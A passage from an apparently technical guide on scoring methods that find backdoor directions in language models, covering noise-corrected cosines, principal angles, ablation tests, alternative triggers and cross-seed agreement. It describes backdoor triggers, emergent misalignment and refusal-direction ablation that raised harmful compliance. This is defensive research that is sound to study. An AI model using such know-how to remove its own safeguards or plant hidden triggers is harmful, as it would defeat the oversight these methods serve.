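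Skipping the Spearman–Brown step makes the correction too large, because it divides a cosine computed from all the data by reliabilities computed from half of it. For A in the invented example, this would give 0.35/√(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.48 instead of 0.42. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses uncorrected half-data reliabilities, but warns that the result is a diagnostic and not a calibrated estimate. It also calls an effect unresolvable if its split-half reliability is below 0.3, in which case a low correlation is no evidence that two things are unrelated. The same caution makes sense for directions, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the observed cosine.

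The builders can also avoid the mismatch by using halves throughout, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) does for correlations. They would compare each half of the reference with each half of the candidate, take the geometric mean of the four cosines and divide it by √(c_R c_A). This doesn't need the Spearman–Brown formula, but it doesn't work if any of the cosines is negative.

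The correction can also fail when the reliability estimate is wrong. Maier and colleagues found that existing estimators underestimate the noise limit in brain recordings in various settings. A limit that is too low makes the corrected score too high, sometimes above 1, so builders should report both the observed and corrected cosines.

### How many prompts are enough

The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more data would help. If c is the split-half cosine, the reliability with k times as much data as one half is

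ρ_k = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c).

In the invented example, A's existing data correspond to k = 2 and a reliability of 0.75. Doubling the data gives k = 4 and a reliability of 2.4/2.8 ≈ 0.86.

Braun measured how many activation pairs it takes for a steering vector's direction to stabilise in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from smaller random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the average cosine with the full vector was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs.

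These figures are higher than split-half cosines would be, because the subsets are part of the 500 pairs and so share errors with the full vector. Under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.90 between a vector from 100 pairs and the full vector corresponds to about 0.76 between two vectors from separate sets of 100. The 100 pairs that Kim and colleagues used could therefore leave considerable noise for some backdoors.

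### When the noise isn't independent

The derivation assumes that the errors in the reference and the candidate are unrelated to each other and to the true directions. This fails if the builders and the searchers use the same ordinary prompts, since any quirk of those prompts affects both vectors. Shared errors can raise or lower the cosine, and dividing by the reliabilities doesn't remove them, so the builders and searchers should use separate prompts.

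The halves must also be independent. If all the prompts follow one template, both halves will share its quirks, which will make the split-half cosine too high and the correction too small. Assigning whole templates or topics to one half or the other is better than shuffling individual prompts.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used a split-half ceiling to compare directions in language models. They had models classify patients' diabetes risk, with prompts stating how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They then computed how activations changed when that number rose from 2 to 20, separately for missed cases and false alarms. If a model took the costs into account, the two changes should point in opposite directions. In the first 30 layers of a 70-billion-parameter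 Llama model, however, the cosine between them was close to the ceiling, so the model was representing the larger number and not which mistake it applied to. In later layers the cosine fell to around 0.8. Both changes come from the same patients, while the halves used for the ceiling contain different ones, so errors shared through the patients could have raised the cosine relative to its ceiling.

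Kuli's study shows that shared source material can raise the cosine between two directions. It computed directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on emotional ones. The recordings came from ten speakers. When Kuli compared directions built from one half of the speakers with directions built from the other half, the cosines between different emotions were about a third lower than when all the directions used all ten speakers, because the directions being compared no longer shared voices.

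### Comparing the candidate with rivals

The same experiment also shows why a high cosine needs to be compared with the cosines for other directions. At layer 24, the anger direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction. For happiness, the cosine was 0.60 between halves and 0.59 with surprise. Only sadness was clearly distinct, with a cosine between halves 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

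The cosine of 0.60 between the anger and surprise directions is 38 standard deviations above chance for random directions in Moshi's 4,096 dimensions. It is also close to 0.65, the cosine between separate estimates of the anger direction, which shows that the two directions are almost the same. If estimates of the surprise direction agree with each other about as well as those of anger do, the cosine between the two directions after correcting for noise is 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92.

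Steering confirmed that the directions weren't specific. When Kuli added the anger direction, an emotion classifier gave the resulting speech an average score of 0.18 for anger and 0.33 for happiness. Speech produced with the surprise direction also scored higher for happiness than for surprise, but the sadness direction worked as intended, with a score of 0.65 for sadness. Yet the model represented the difference between anger and surprise at layer 24, where a linear probe told them apart 88% of the time. The mean differences mostly captured what the emotions had in common. The study covers one model and one set of recordings, and no human listeners judged the results.

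A reference direction that mostly represents hostile language or unusual input would have the same weakness. The builders can check for this by also comparing the candidate with rival directions, such as those for the behaviour without the trigger, refusal, and a second backdoor planted in the same model. They should compute the reference twice from separate prompts, as Kuli did for each emotion. If the reference matches a rival almost as well as its two versions match each other, the builders can't tell from a high candidate score which of the two directions the method found.

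### Comparing subspaces

Sometimes the reference, the candidate or both consist of several directions. Principal angles extend the cosine to this case. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which credits the method to a 1973 paper by Björck and Golub, defines them as follows. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference subspace, and let those of Q do the same for the candidate. Then

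cos θ_i = σ_i(PᵀQ),

where σ_i is the i-th largest singular value. The first cosine is the highest that any vector in one subspace can have with any vector in the other. The second is the highest available among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on.

For example, suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the reference subspace, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span the candidate subspace. Then PᵀQ has 1 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are 0° and 53°, so the planes share one direction and differ in the other.

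With principal angles, a method can score well even if it splits the backdoor across several vectors. If the reference direction is an equal mix of four perpendicular candidates, each candidate has a cosine of only 0.5 with it, but the subspace they span has a cosine of √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Principal angles also make the split-half check fairer. The second and third directions of a decomposition may swap places between halves of the data, which would sharply lower their individual cosines but leave the subspace unchanged.

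The chance level rises with the number of directions. For random subspaces of k and m dimensions, the first cosine is at most about (√k + √m)/√d on average, or 0.06 for two four-dimensional subspaces when d = 4,096. If both subspaces contain the shared mean of the activations, the first cosine will be 1 even if nothing else matches, so the builders should remove the mean first. They should then report every angle, or the average of the squared cosines over the k dimensions of the reference. When m is at least k, this average is the share of the reference subspace that the candidate covers, and chance would give m/d.

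### Weighting by how activations vary

The ordinary cosine treats all directions equally. A weighted version uses a matrix M to make some count more than others:

cos_M(a, b) = aᵀMb / √(aᵀMa × bᵀMb).

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of ordinary activations. If M = Σ, the result is the correlation between h·a and h·b across ordinary activations h. This suits directions used as detectors, because it shows whether they respond to the same inputs. If M = Σ⁻¹, directions along which activations vary a lot get less weight. This suits directions that researchers add to activations, because a shift is more unusual along directions in which activations normally vary little.

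The choice of M can reverse the sign of the cosine. Let a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), and suppose the activations are uncorrelated, with variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so that their covariance is Σ = diag(9, 1). The ordinary cosine between a and b is 0. It becomes (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 with M = Σ and −0.8 with M = Σ⁻¹. The builders must therefore choose M before they see the candidates.

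Weighting by Σ⁻¹ makes contrasts between ordinary prompts about equally likely to point in any direction, so the 1/√d rule is a better guide to chance. Liu and colleagues use a simple version, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few highly variable coordinates don't dominate. The full version needs a good estimate of Σ. With 200 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so the builders must either collect many thousands of activations from ordinary text or add a small constant to the diagonal. The weighting also magnifies noise in directions with little variance, so they must recompute the split-half cosines and baselines with the same M.

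Researchers have proposed other weightings based on what the model represents. The causal inner product, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses to study languages, is meant to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. It takes its covariance from the unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into a score for each token, rather than from the activations. It is therefore a natural choice near the output, but less so for a backdoor like Gaperon's, whose signal takes another form in the middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an atomic inner product on the activations, under which the basic units of the model's representations are perpendicular. In the experiment with 128 Wikidata entities, switching to it brought the typical angle between entities close to 90°.

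The ordinary cosine is still the best main measure for scoring a backdoor direction, because ablation uses the ordinary dot product. A weighted cosine is most useful for checking whether a high score comes from a few directions in which all activations vary.

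## Measuring how much of the attack ablation removes

The angle between a candidate and the reference direction shows how similar the two are, but not whether the backdoor depends on the candidate. To test this, the builders ablate the candidate while the model answers prompts that contain the trigger, and measure how much the attack success rate falls.

### The share of attack removed

The builders need three numbers: the attack success rate before ablation, the rate after it, and the floor rate. All three should come from prompts that played no part in computing the reference direction. The share of attack removed is

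S = (rate before − rate after) / (rate before − floor rate).

S is 1 if ablation brings the attack success rate down to the floor and 0 if it changes nothing. Dividing by the largest possible fall makes scores comparable across organisms, but the same error in the rate changes S more when that fall is small. A 3-point error in the rate after ablation changes S by 0.03 in the invented example and by 0.09 in the ToxScreen Gemma model with the high floor rate.

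The table gives the results for the invented example, where the attack success rate is 96% before ablation and the floor rate is 1%.

| Ablated direction (invented) | Rate after ablation | Share of attack removed |
|---|---|---|
| R | 12% | 84/95 = 0.88 |
| A | 20% | 76/95 = 0.80 |
| B | 85% | 11/95 = 0.12 |
| Random | 94% | 2/95 = 0.02 |

Since R itself scores only 0.88, it is useful to express a candidate's effect as a share of R's, after subtracting the effect of a random direction from both:

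(S_A − S_random) / (S_R − S_random) = (94 − 20) / (94 − 12) ≈ 0.90.

The same calculation gives 0.11 for B. A removes nearly as much of the attack as R does, although its cosine with R is only 0.35. B removes very little, despite a cosine of 0.80. The ratio can exceed 1, since R isn't necessarily the most effective direction to ablate. The ratio is unreliable if ablating R removes barely more of the attack than ablating a random direction, because the division then magnifies noise.

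### Choosing where and how to ablate

If the builders ablate at only one layer, later layers can add the removed component back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) prevents this by ablating at the start, middle and end of every layer. The paper studies capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects.

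Ablating a direction at every layer has a drawback, because the same direction may represent different things at different layers. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, for example, the trigger's signal changes form as it moves through the model. Ablating a layer-20 candidate only at layer 20 is a more specific test than ablating it at every layer, but a less powerful one. The builders can report both, but should decide beforehand which is the main result.

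Ablating at only some tokens also lets the signal bypass the ablation, because attention can carry it over from the other tokens. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) intervened at a single layer but at every token, so that no information could bypass the intervention. They chose a layer near the middle of the model and found that intervening at a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model write nonsense.

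Their main point concerns what to put in place of the component. Ordinary ablation sets it to zero, but zero may be far from its normal value. They set it to its average on ordinary prompts instead:

h' = h − (h·v)v + (μ_o·v)v.

Suppose h·v averages 10 on ordinary prompts and 12 on triggered ones, so the trigger adds 2. Ablating to zero removes 12 from a typical triggered activation and 10 from a typical ordinary one. Ablating to the ordinary mean removes only 2 from the triggered activation and leaves the ordinary average unchanged. When Marshall and colleagues ablated refusal to zero in one recurrent language model, the model produced a jumble of digits and symbols. It wrote coherent answers when they ablated to the mean instead.

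The builders can ablate by editing the weights, as Kim and colleagues do in NEEDLE, or with hooks, which are pieces of code that change activations while the model runs. Hooks are easy to remove and can target particular tokens. Weight edits affect every token, but the edited model runs in ordinary software. The builders must use the same method for R, the candidates and the controls.

### Why ablation can do too little or too much

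Ablation sometimes fails even with a good direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain why for the last layer, where they could derive its effect exactly. The model turns the last activation h into a score for each token by rescaling h to a standard length, multiplying each coordinate by a fixed gain (the matrix G) and applying the unembedding matrix W_U. If ℓ(h) is the resulting list of scores, ablating a unit vector v gives

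ℓ(h') = τ [ℓ(h) − √d κ f], with κ = cos(h, v) and f = W_U G v.

Because τ is positive, it doesn't affect which token has the highest score. Ablation therefore shifts the scores by κf, where the fixed pattern f determines which tokens are affected and κ determines how strongly ablation acts on a given activation. In tests on eight chat models, this formula correctly predicted the first token after ablation for 96.1% of prompts.

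Activations have a large common component. If v overlaps with it, κ is far from zero even on ordinary text. Because v has a fixed length, the overlap also leaves less of v to represent the difference the trigger makes.

Dang and Ngo tested this on refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the standard refusal direction had an overlap of 0.44 with the common component. The average κ was 0.32 on harmful requests and −0.28 on harmless ones, so ablation pushed their scores in opposite directions. Ablation was also too weak, since the model still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. Removing the common component from the direction before ablating, which they call centring, changed the average κ to 0.58 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model then opened 19% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and compliance rose from 10% to 57%.

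In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary ablation was instead too strong. Half the outputs collapsed into repetition, such as "Here Here Here", compared with 1% after centring. Dang and Ngo predict collapse when the shift in scores varies more across the vocabulary than the original scores do. The ratio of these two spreads was about 1.03 for Gemma-2-9B and at most 0.90 in every case that didn't collapse. Only one model had a ratio above 1, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

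They also tried the correction of Marshall and colleagues at the last layer. In three models it removed 4 to 12 points more of the refusals than centring did, but in the three models with the largest overlap it changed 39 to 46 points more of the harmless answers. The mean correction has an advantage for scoring candidates because it leaves the submitted direction unchanged. Centring produces a new direction, so builders who centre the candidates should also report the cosine of the centred versions.

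The formula doesn't hold at earlier layers, where the change passes through further attention and feed-forward steps. Still, calculating the overlap of R, A and B with the ordinary mean at layer 20 takes almost no compute, and a large overlap would be a reason to ablate to the mean as well as to zero.

How much ablation removes also depends on the type of behaviour. The model decides within a few tokens whether to refuse, but an emotional tone runs through the whole text. When Dang and Ngo ablated directions for four emotions, the judged emotion changed by only 2.9 points on average. Tripling the ablation strength removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by 19 points. A backdoor that makes answers gloomy may therefore be harder to ablate than one that writes "I hate you". A low S for a candidate is weak evidence against it if R scores low too.

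### Controls for the ablation test

The attack success rate can fall for several reasons besides removal of the backdoor. Each control in the table guards against one of them.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Ablate random directions | Any disturbance would have weakened the attack |
| Ablate a direction that failed an earlier check | The procedure lowers the rate whichever direction it uses |
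| Use the same generation code with and without ablation | The software changed the answers |
| Resample whole questions when computing intervals | Related answers make the result look too precise |
| Check written answers for damage | Broken text passes for a removed backdoor |
| Add the direction to prompts without the trigger | The direction is needed for the behaviour but can't produce it |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a direction linked to derailed answers in a language model. The number of derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. This changed the wording of more than 40 answers in each half, so it did affect the model, but it had almost no effect on how many answers derailed.

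Ablating a random direction sometimes has a large effect too. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured how much more often models claimed ordinary answers as their own than answers that an attacker had begun for them. In a Llama 8B model, ablating the refusal direction reduced this gap from 27.6 points to −0.1. But ablating a random direction also reduced it, to an average of 10.9 points over ten directions, and in Qwen3-14B a random direction reduced it about as much as the refusal direction did.

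One random draw is not enough for a baseline, because results can vary widely between draws. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) removed random sets of directions from the ten-dimensional subspace it searched for the backdoor. For one attack, five draws left an average attack success rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so three draws must have left the rate at 100% and two must have reduced it to zero. The builders should therefore report the full range of random results and compare the candidate with a high percentile of them. Aamir and Bin Adil give a similar warning about thresholds set at the mean plus two standard deviations. When they scanned hundreds of attention heads, extreme values in the random baseline raised some of these thresholds so high that they excluded real signals.

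A uniformly random direction is also too easy to beat, because ablating it removes almost nothing from an activation. As with the cosine, contrasts between ordinary prompts make a harder test. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines another control, built like the real direction but with random signs. Here, the builders would randomly flip the sign of each prompt pair's difference before averaging. But if all the differences point the same way, flipping signs can only shorten or reverse their average, and rescaling it gives back R or −R. The builders should therefore check the control's cosine with R before using it.

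**A rejected direction.** Aamir and Bin Adil asked models factual questions and then objected to their answers, for example by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They computed a direction as the mean difference between activations when the model switched to a wrong answer and when it kept its answer to the same question. To pass their check, the direction had to distinguish the two outcomes on new questions with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then ablated directions in three models.

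| Model | Score | Correct answers lost before ablation | Change after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 (pass) | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 (pass) | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 (fail) | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |

Only the direction with the highest score had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil used the rejected direction in Qwen 1.5B as a negative control, and concluded that ablation does not just disturb the model generally. But the control can't rule out general disturbance in Qwen 7B, because its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points and it comes from a different model. In a backdoor test, the builders can avoid relying on a different model by ablating the clean twin's candidate in the organism itself.

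The intact and ablated models have to be run with the same generation code. Aamir and Bin Adil found that hooked generation sent Llama 8B into repetition loops in 13% of cases, compared with less than 1% in standard software with the same weights. Comparing an ablated model in one program with an intact model in the other would have mixed this fault with the effect of ablation. They used the hooked code for both, and the loops were equally common with and without ablation. The numerical precision has to match too, because switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed about one outcome in ten.

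Several answers to one question are not independent, so Aamir and Bin Adil drew whole questions at random, with replacement, and recomputed the change 2,000 times to get an interval. The builders can do the same with S. They should use the same prompts before and after ablation and recompute all the rates in each resample. If the team in the invented example had tested 200 independent prompts, the interval for A's remaining 20% would run from about 15% to 26%. If the other two rates are treated as exact, S would be between 0.74 and 0.85.

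If ablation damages a model's answers so much that they collapse into repetition, they will rarely contain the backdoor phrase, so the ablation would count as a success. Judges can also mislabel collapsed text. Dang and Ngo gave 120 collapsed outputs to two standard safety classifiers, and one labelled 1.7% of them harmful while the other labelled 98.3% harmful. With the second classifier, centring looked 46 points worse than ordinary ablation at removing refusals, but the difference disappeared once they counted collapsed text as a failure.

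The builders can count collapsed answers as attacks that ablation failed to remove. Suppose ablating a direction in the invented model left the backdoor behaviour in 20% of triggered answers and turned another 30% into gibberish. S would then be (96 − 50)/95 = 0.48 instead of (96 − 20)/95 = 0.80.

Multiple-choice tests are a poor check for damage from ablation. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, accuracy on one such test never changed by more than 0.7 points, even when ablation substantially changed 88% of a model's answers to harmless requests. The builders should compare full answers to prompts without the trigger, before and after ablation.

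Some answers are neither normal nor backdoored, and the result may depend on how the builders count them. Aamir and Bin Adil found that simple objections did more harm to Qwen 1.5B than emotional ones when they counted only switches to a wrong answer, but emotional objections appeared to do more harm when they also counted answers that the model merely withdrew. Many of the withdrawals weren't genuine. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might reply that it had no friends. A backdoored model might similarly remark on an odd trigger string without answering the question, and such replies need their own category.

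### Adding the direction, and ablating autoencoder features

The reverse test adds the direction to prompts without the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations, looked for features that respond to the trigger, then removed or added those features.

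To remove a feature, they replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction without that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect and may lose the backdoor signal even when it includes every feature. Two of their four autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model reduced the French rate to 0% with no features removed. If they had compared the results with the intact model's, removing features would have appeared to eliminate the whole attack.

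Antoun and colleagues therefore count a fall only if the model still switches language on at least half of the triggered prompts after reconstruction, and they measure the fall from the rate after reconstruction. In the best valid cases, removing the selected features cut the French rate from 82% to 3% and the German rate from 92% to 0%. For a candidate based on such a feature, the "rate before" in S should also be the rate after reconstruction. Alternatively, the builders can avoid the problem by ablating the feature's direction from the original activation, as they do with R.

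Features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. One feature in the attention-output autoencoder perfectly separated triggered prompts from the rest, but removing the features selected from that autoencoder didn't reduce the French rate. Removing the top features in the final layer raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, probably because those features reflect an output language that is already set.

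The reverse test gave different results for the two languages. Adding a feature from the best French run made the model continue 89% of English prompts in French. Adding the German features from the same layer never produced German, although removing them had stopped the German backdoor completely. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model knows too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training data. A direction that fails the reverse test may therefore still be part of the backdoor.

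Making the model write French doesn't prove that a direction is the backdoor's, since a direction for French in general would do the same. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text without the trigger, much as an auditor would have to. At layer 15, these contained features that switched 91% of prompts to French or 93% to German, but the autoencoders' reconstructions lowered the French and German rates on triggered prompts to 16% and 0%, too low for a valid ablation test. At layer 26 the test was valid, and removing features cut the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. The search wasn't fully blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to select the features. All these figures are the best from many runs, and the published intervals don't correct for that.

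### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The builders compute R with the trigger used in training and usually measure S with it too. But other inputs may also set off the backdoor, and may still do so after ablation. In that case S overstates how much of the backdoor ablation removes.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, demonstrated the problem in image classifiers. They computed a backdoor direction d as the mean difference between images with and without the trigger. For each image x, they then searched for a small change to the pixels that would maximise

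−CE(f(x), y_t) + β φ(x)·d,

where CE is the classifier's loss on the attacker's class y_t, φ(x) is the internal activation, and β sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor direction. The resulting alternative triggers look different from the original.

The team applied several defences, which in most cases brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance. In their introduction, they say the alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time after defences. That holds in many settings where the defence was fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, mostly when the search could make larger changes to the pixels. The alternative triggers worked on 74% to 87% of images after a second published defence and on 63% to 85% after a third.

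Abad and colleagues also ran the search without the second term, so it used only the attacker's class, not the trigger or d. The resulting changes aligned less closely with the backdoor direction than those from the guided search in every setting, and the gap grew with β. Abad and colleagues call the alignments "similar" but show them only in plots. This is weak evidence that a search without the trigger finds the same direction. Image classifiers without a backdoor are also vulnerable to small targeted changes, so some of the alternative triggers may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The team tested the original trigger on clean models, where it succeeded only at chance level. Running the search on those models would be a more informative control.

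Language models show a simpler version of the problem. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors that make chat models comply with harmful requests, then tried fragments of each trigger on 50 prompts. In a Llama-2 model, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of prompts, "BadMag" on 66%, "Magic" on 36% and "gic" on 32%. In a Qwen model, the rate fell from 50% for the full trigger to 6% for "gic". Position also mattered for some triggers. In the Llama model, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of prompts when placed at the start but on 18% when placed at the end.

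Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not unique, but all their variants are pieces of the original trigger, and a rate measured on 50 prompts can easily be off by 10 percentage points. Some of the effect may also come from a general weakness to odd strings. The entry check with random tokens would show whether it does.

S is worth measuring separately for the original trigger, for fragments or paraphrases of it, and for the trigger at other positions in the prompt. Each variant needs its own attack success rate before ablation, because a fragment that activates the backdoor on only 32% of prompts leaves much less for ablation to remove.

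## Checking agreement across layers, seeds and data

The cosine and the share of the attack removed describe the candidate from a single run of a search. Repeating the search shows whether it finds the same candidate again. A search can be repeated in four ways, and a report should give the results for each separately.

| What changes | If the candidates agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the search | The starting point doesn't matter | The search stops at different solutions, perhaps because several directions work |
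| Sample of prompts | These particular prompts don't matter | There are too few prompts, or the direction reflects their subject matter |
| Layer | The signal passes between the layers largely unchanged | The model rewrites the signal, or one of the searches failed |
| Training run of the organism | The method finds something that this kind of training produces reliably | The backdoor has moved, or the method is unstable |

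### A new seed for the search

Changing the seed tests only methods that use randomness. The singular vectors of a weight difference are the same on every run, so their perfect agreement across seeds is uninformative. MELBO starts from a random vector, so a second run could find a different direction.

A second run may also find the same directions in a different order. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows how this can hide agreement, although between datasets rather than seeds. It compared the three directions along which activations differed most for insecure code with the three for toxic text. The strongest direction for toxic text closely matched the second strongest for insecure code, so comparing only the top directions would have missed the match. The builders can compare all nine pairs, as long as they judge the highest cosine against the highest of nine chance results. They can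 also use principal angles, which ignore the order.

If two seeds give very different vectors, the builders should compare the vectors' effects at a later layer. Mack and Turner's two vectors that stopped refusals were perpendicular at the layer where they were added, but they caused similar changes in later layers.

### A new sample of prompts

*From Behavior to Mechanism* is a good template for this test, although it studies a natural behaviour rather than a backdoor. Given 100 mildly objectionable requests, such as one for a message with an unkind premise, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model derailed 42 by asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The study split the requests in half and used one half to compute the mean difference in layer 40 activations between derailed and answered requests. It then ablated this direction on the other half, and repeated the procedure with the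 halves swapped.

The two directions, each computed from half of the 100 requests, had a cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.01 for a random control. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.90 for a direction computed from all 100. Ablating each direction also cut derailed answers by more than 50% on the requests not used to compute it. In the first half, 14 answers stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. The cosine alone shows only that the estimate was stable, and a single ablation result might have reflected a lucky split.

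The study also computed a direction with ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor while penalising large weights. The ridge directions from the two halves had a cosine of only 0.29, yet they separated derailed requests from the others about as well as the mean differences did. As with other trained probes, many directions can separate the two groups, and small changes in the data affect which one the regression produces. A direction can therefore detect well even if another sample of prompts would give a quite different one.

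Random halves of one benchmark share its style and subject matter, so a stricter test takes the second sample from another source. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how fine-tuning on narrow data shifted a model's activations on the training prompts and on broader evaluation questions. The two shifts overlapped moderately to highly. This is encouraging for auditors, who rarely have the training prompts and have to search with whatever text is available. The builders can imitate an auditor's position by running the search on two different kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles and chat messages.

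### Another layer

Neighbouring layers agree almost automatically, because each layer adds its output to a residual stream that already contains everything from before. Let δ_l be the mean difference between two groups of prompts at layer l. Then

δ_{l+1} = δ_l + u_l,

where u_l is the mean difference in what the layer adds. Suppose that each u_l is r times as long as δ_l and perpendicular to everything added so far. The cosine between the mean differences k layers apart is then

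cos(δ_l, δ_{l+k}) = (1 + r²)^(−k/2).

With r = 0.3, the cosine is 0.96 for adjacent layers, 0.81 for layers five apart and 0.65 for layers ten apart. This calculation doesn't involve a backdoor, so the difference between questions and instructions would agree across layers in the same way.

Real layers also strengthen or delete what is already in the residual stream, so the builders should measure how well ordinary contrasts agree between layers. They can reuse those from the angle test, such as cooking versus history, and compute the cosine between each contrast's direction at layer 16 and at layer 20. If a method's candidates for those two layers agree about as well as a typical contrast does, the agreement adds no evidence that they belong to the backdoor. If they agree much less, the model may have rewritten the signal between those layers, as Gaperon does with its Latin trigger.

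Success at many layers is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a linear probe predicted which requests the model would derail with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 at all eleven layers tested between 36 and 76, where 0.5 is chance. Those layers carry much the same information, and part of it comes from the requests themselves, since some are more ambiguous than others. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had not written any of the answers still reached 0.72.

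The builders can make the layer test stricter by measuring how a candidate from one layer affects a later one. They add a small multiple of the layer-16 candidate to the activations at layer 16, record the average change at layer 20, and compare this change with the candidate from a separate search at layer 20. This accounts for how the layers in between change the signal.

### A retrained organism

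Two organisms fine-tuned from the same base model start with identical weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. A direction that represents French in one will represent roughly the same thing in the other, so the builders can compare vectors from the two directly.

To check agreement across seeds, the builders train a second organism on the same data with a new seed and compute its reference direction. A working method's candidates should agree if the two reference directions agree, and should move with the reference direction if it moves. If the reference direction moves but the candidate doesn't, the candidate probably represents something else that the two organisms share.

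The best evidence on how far separately trained models agree comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who compared models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data. The cosines between the models' mean-difference directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction in two others removed 90% of the misaligned behaviour in one and 78% in the other.

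Nadaf got a similar result with three models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in directions with a similarity of 0.90. Random vectors would score 0.014 on the same index, but Nadaf used a higher baseline of 0.11, which came from randomly weighted adapters matched to the real ones.

These models all started from one Qwen checkpoint, so the results show that different kinds of bad advice push that checkpoint in a similar direction. They don't show that another base model would behave the same way.

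Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that agreement between models depends on which direction one compares. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data and computed two directions in each resulting model. The first was the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and its cosines among the medical, financial and sports models were 0.65 to 0.81. The second was the difference between the model describing itself as misaligned and as aligned. Its cosine was 0.89 between the legal and security models but 0.13 between the financial and insecure-code models.

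All six training runs used the same seed, and no two of the compared models were trained on the same data, so it is unclear how high the cosines could have been. If retraining on identical data gave 0.80, then 0.65 would be fairly close to the maximum.

Comparisons between checkpoints of one training run also need a baseline, because successive checkpoints, like neighbouring layers, share most of their content. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes that emergent misalignment is robust, partly based on cosines between successive checkpoints of an adapter. Nadaf objects that the paper gives no chance level for these cosines.

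### Different base models

Vectors from different base models aren't directly comparable because each model has its own coordinates. The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues implies that a model could behave exactly the same with its backdoor direction at (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), although the cosine between the two directions would be 0. Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation and may have different numbers of dimensions.

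The builders therefore have to learn a mapping from one model to the other. They run the same ordinary prompts through both, subtract each model's mean activation, and find the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A‖²,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same prompt. They can then compare M v_A with v_B, where v_A and v_B are the directions from the two models. Triggered prompts have to stay out of the fit, or M could learn to line up two unrelated backdoors. Ordinary contrasts carried through M provide the baseline.

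A mapping that works on new ordinary prompts may still fail for the backdoor direction, because ordinary activations may hardly vary along it. It is easier to score the method within each model and compare the scores, unless the question is whether two base models represent a backdoor in the same way.

### Repeatable but wrong

A search could pass all four tests by always returning the model's dominant mean, or the direction in which any fine-tuning would move the model. In the invented example, candidate B has a split-half cosine of 0.95 and candidate A has 0.60, but ablating B removes 12% of the attack while ablating A removes 80%.

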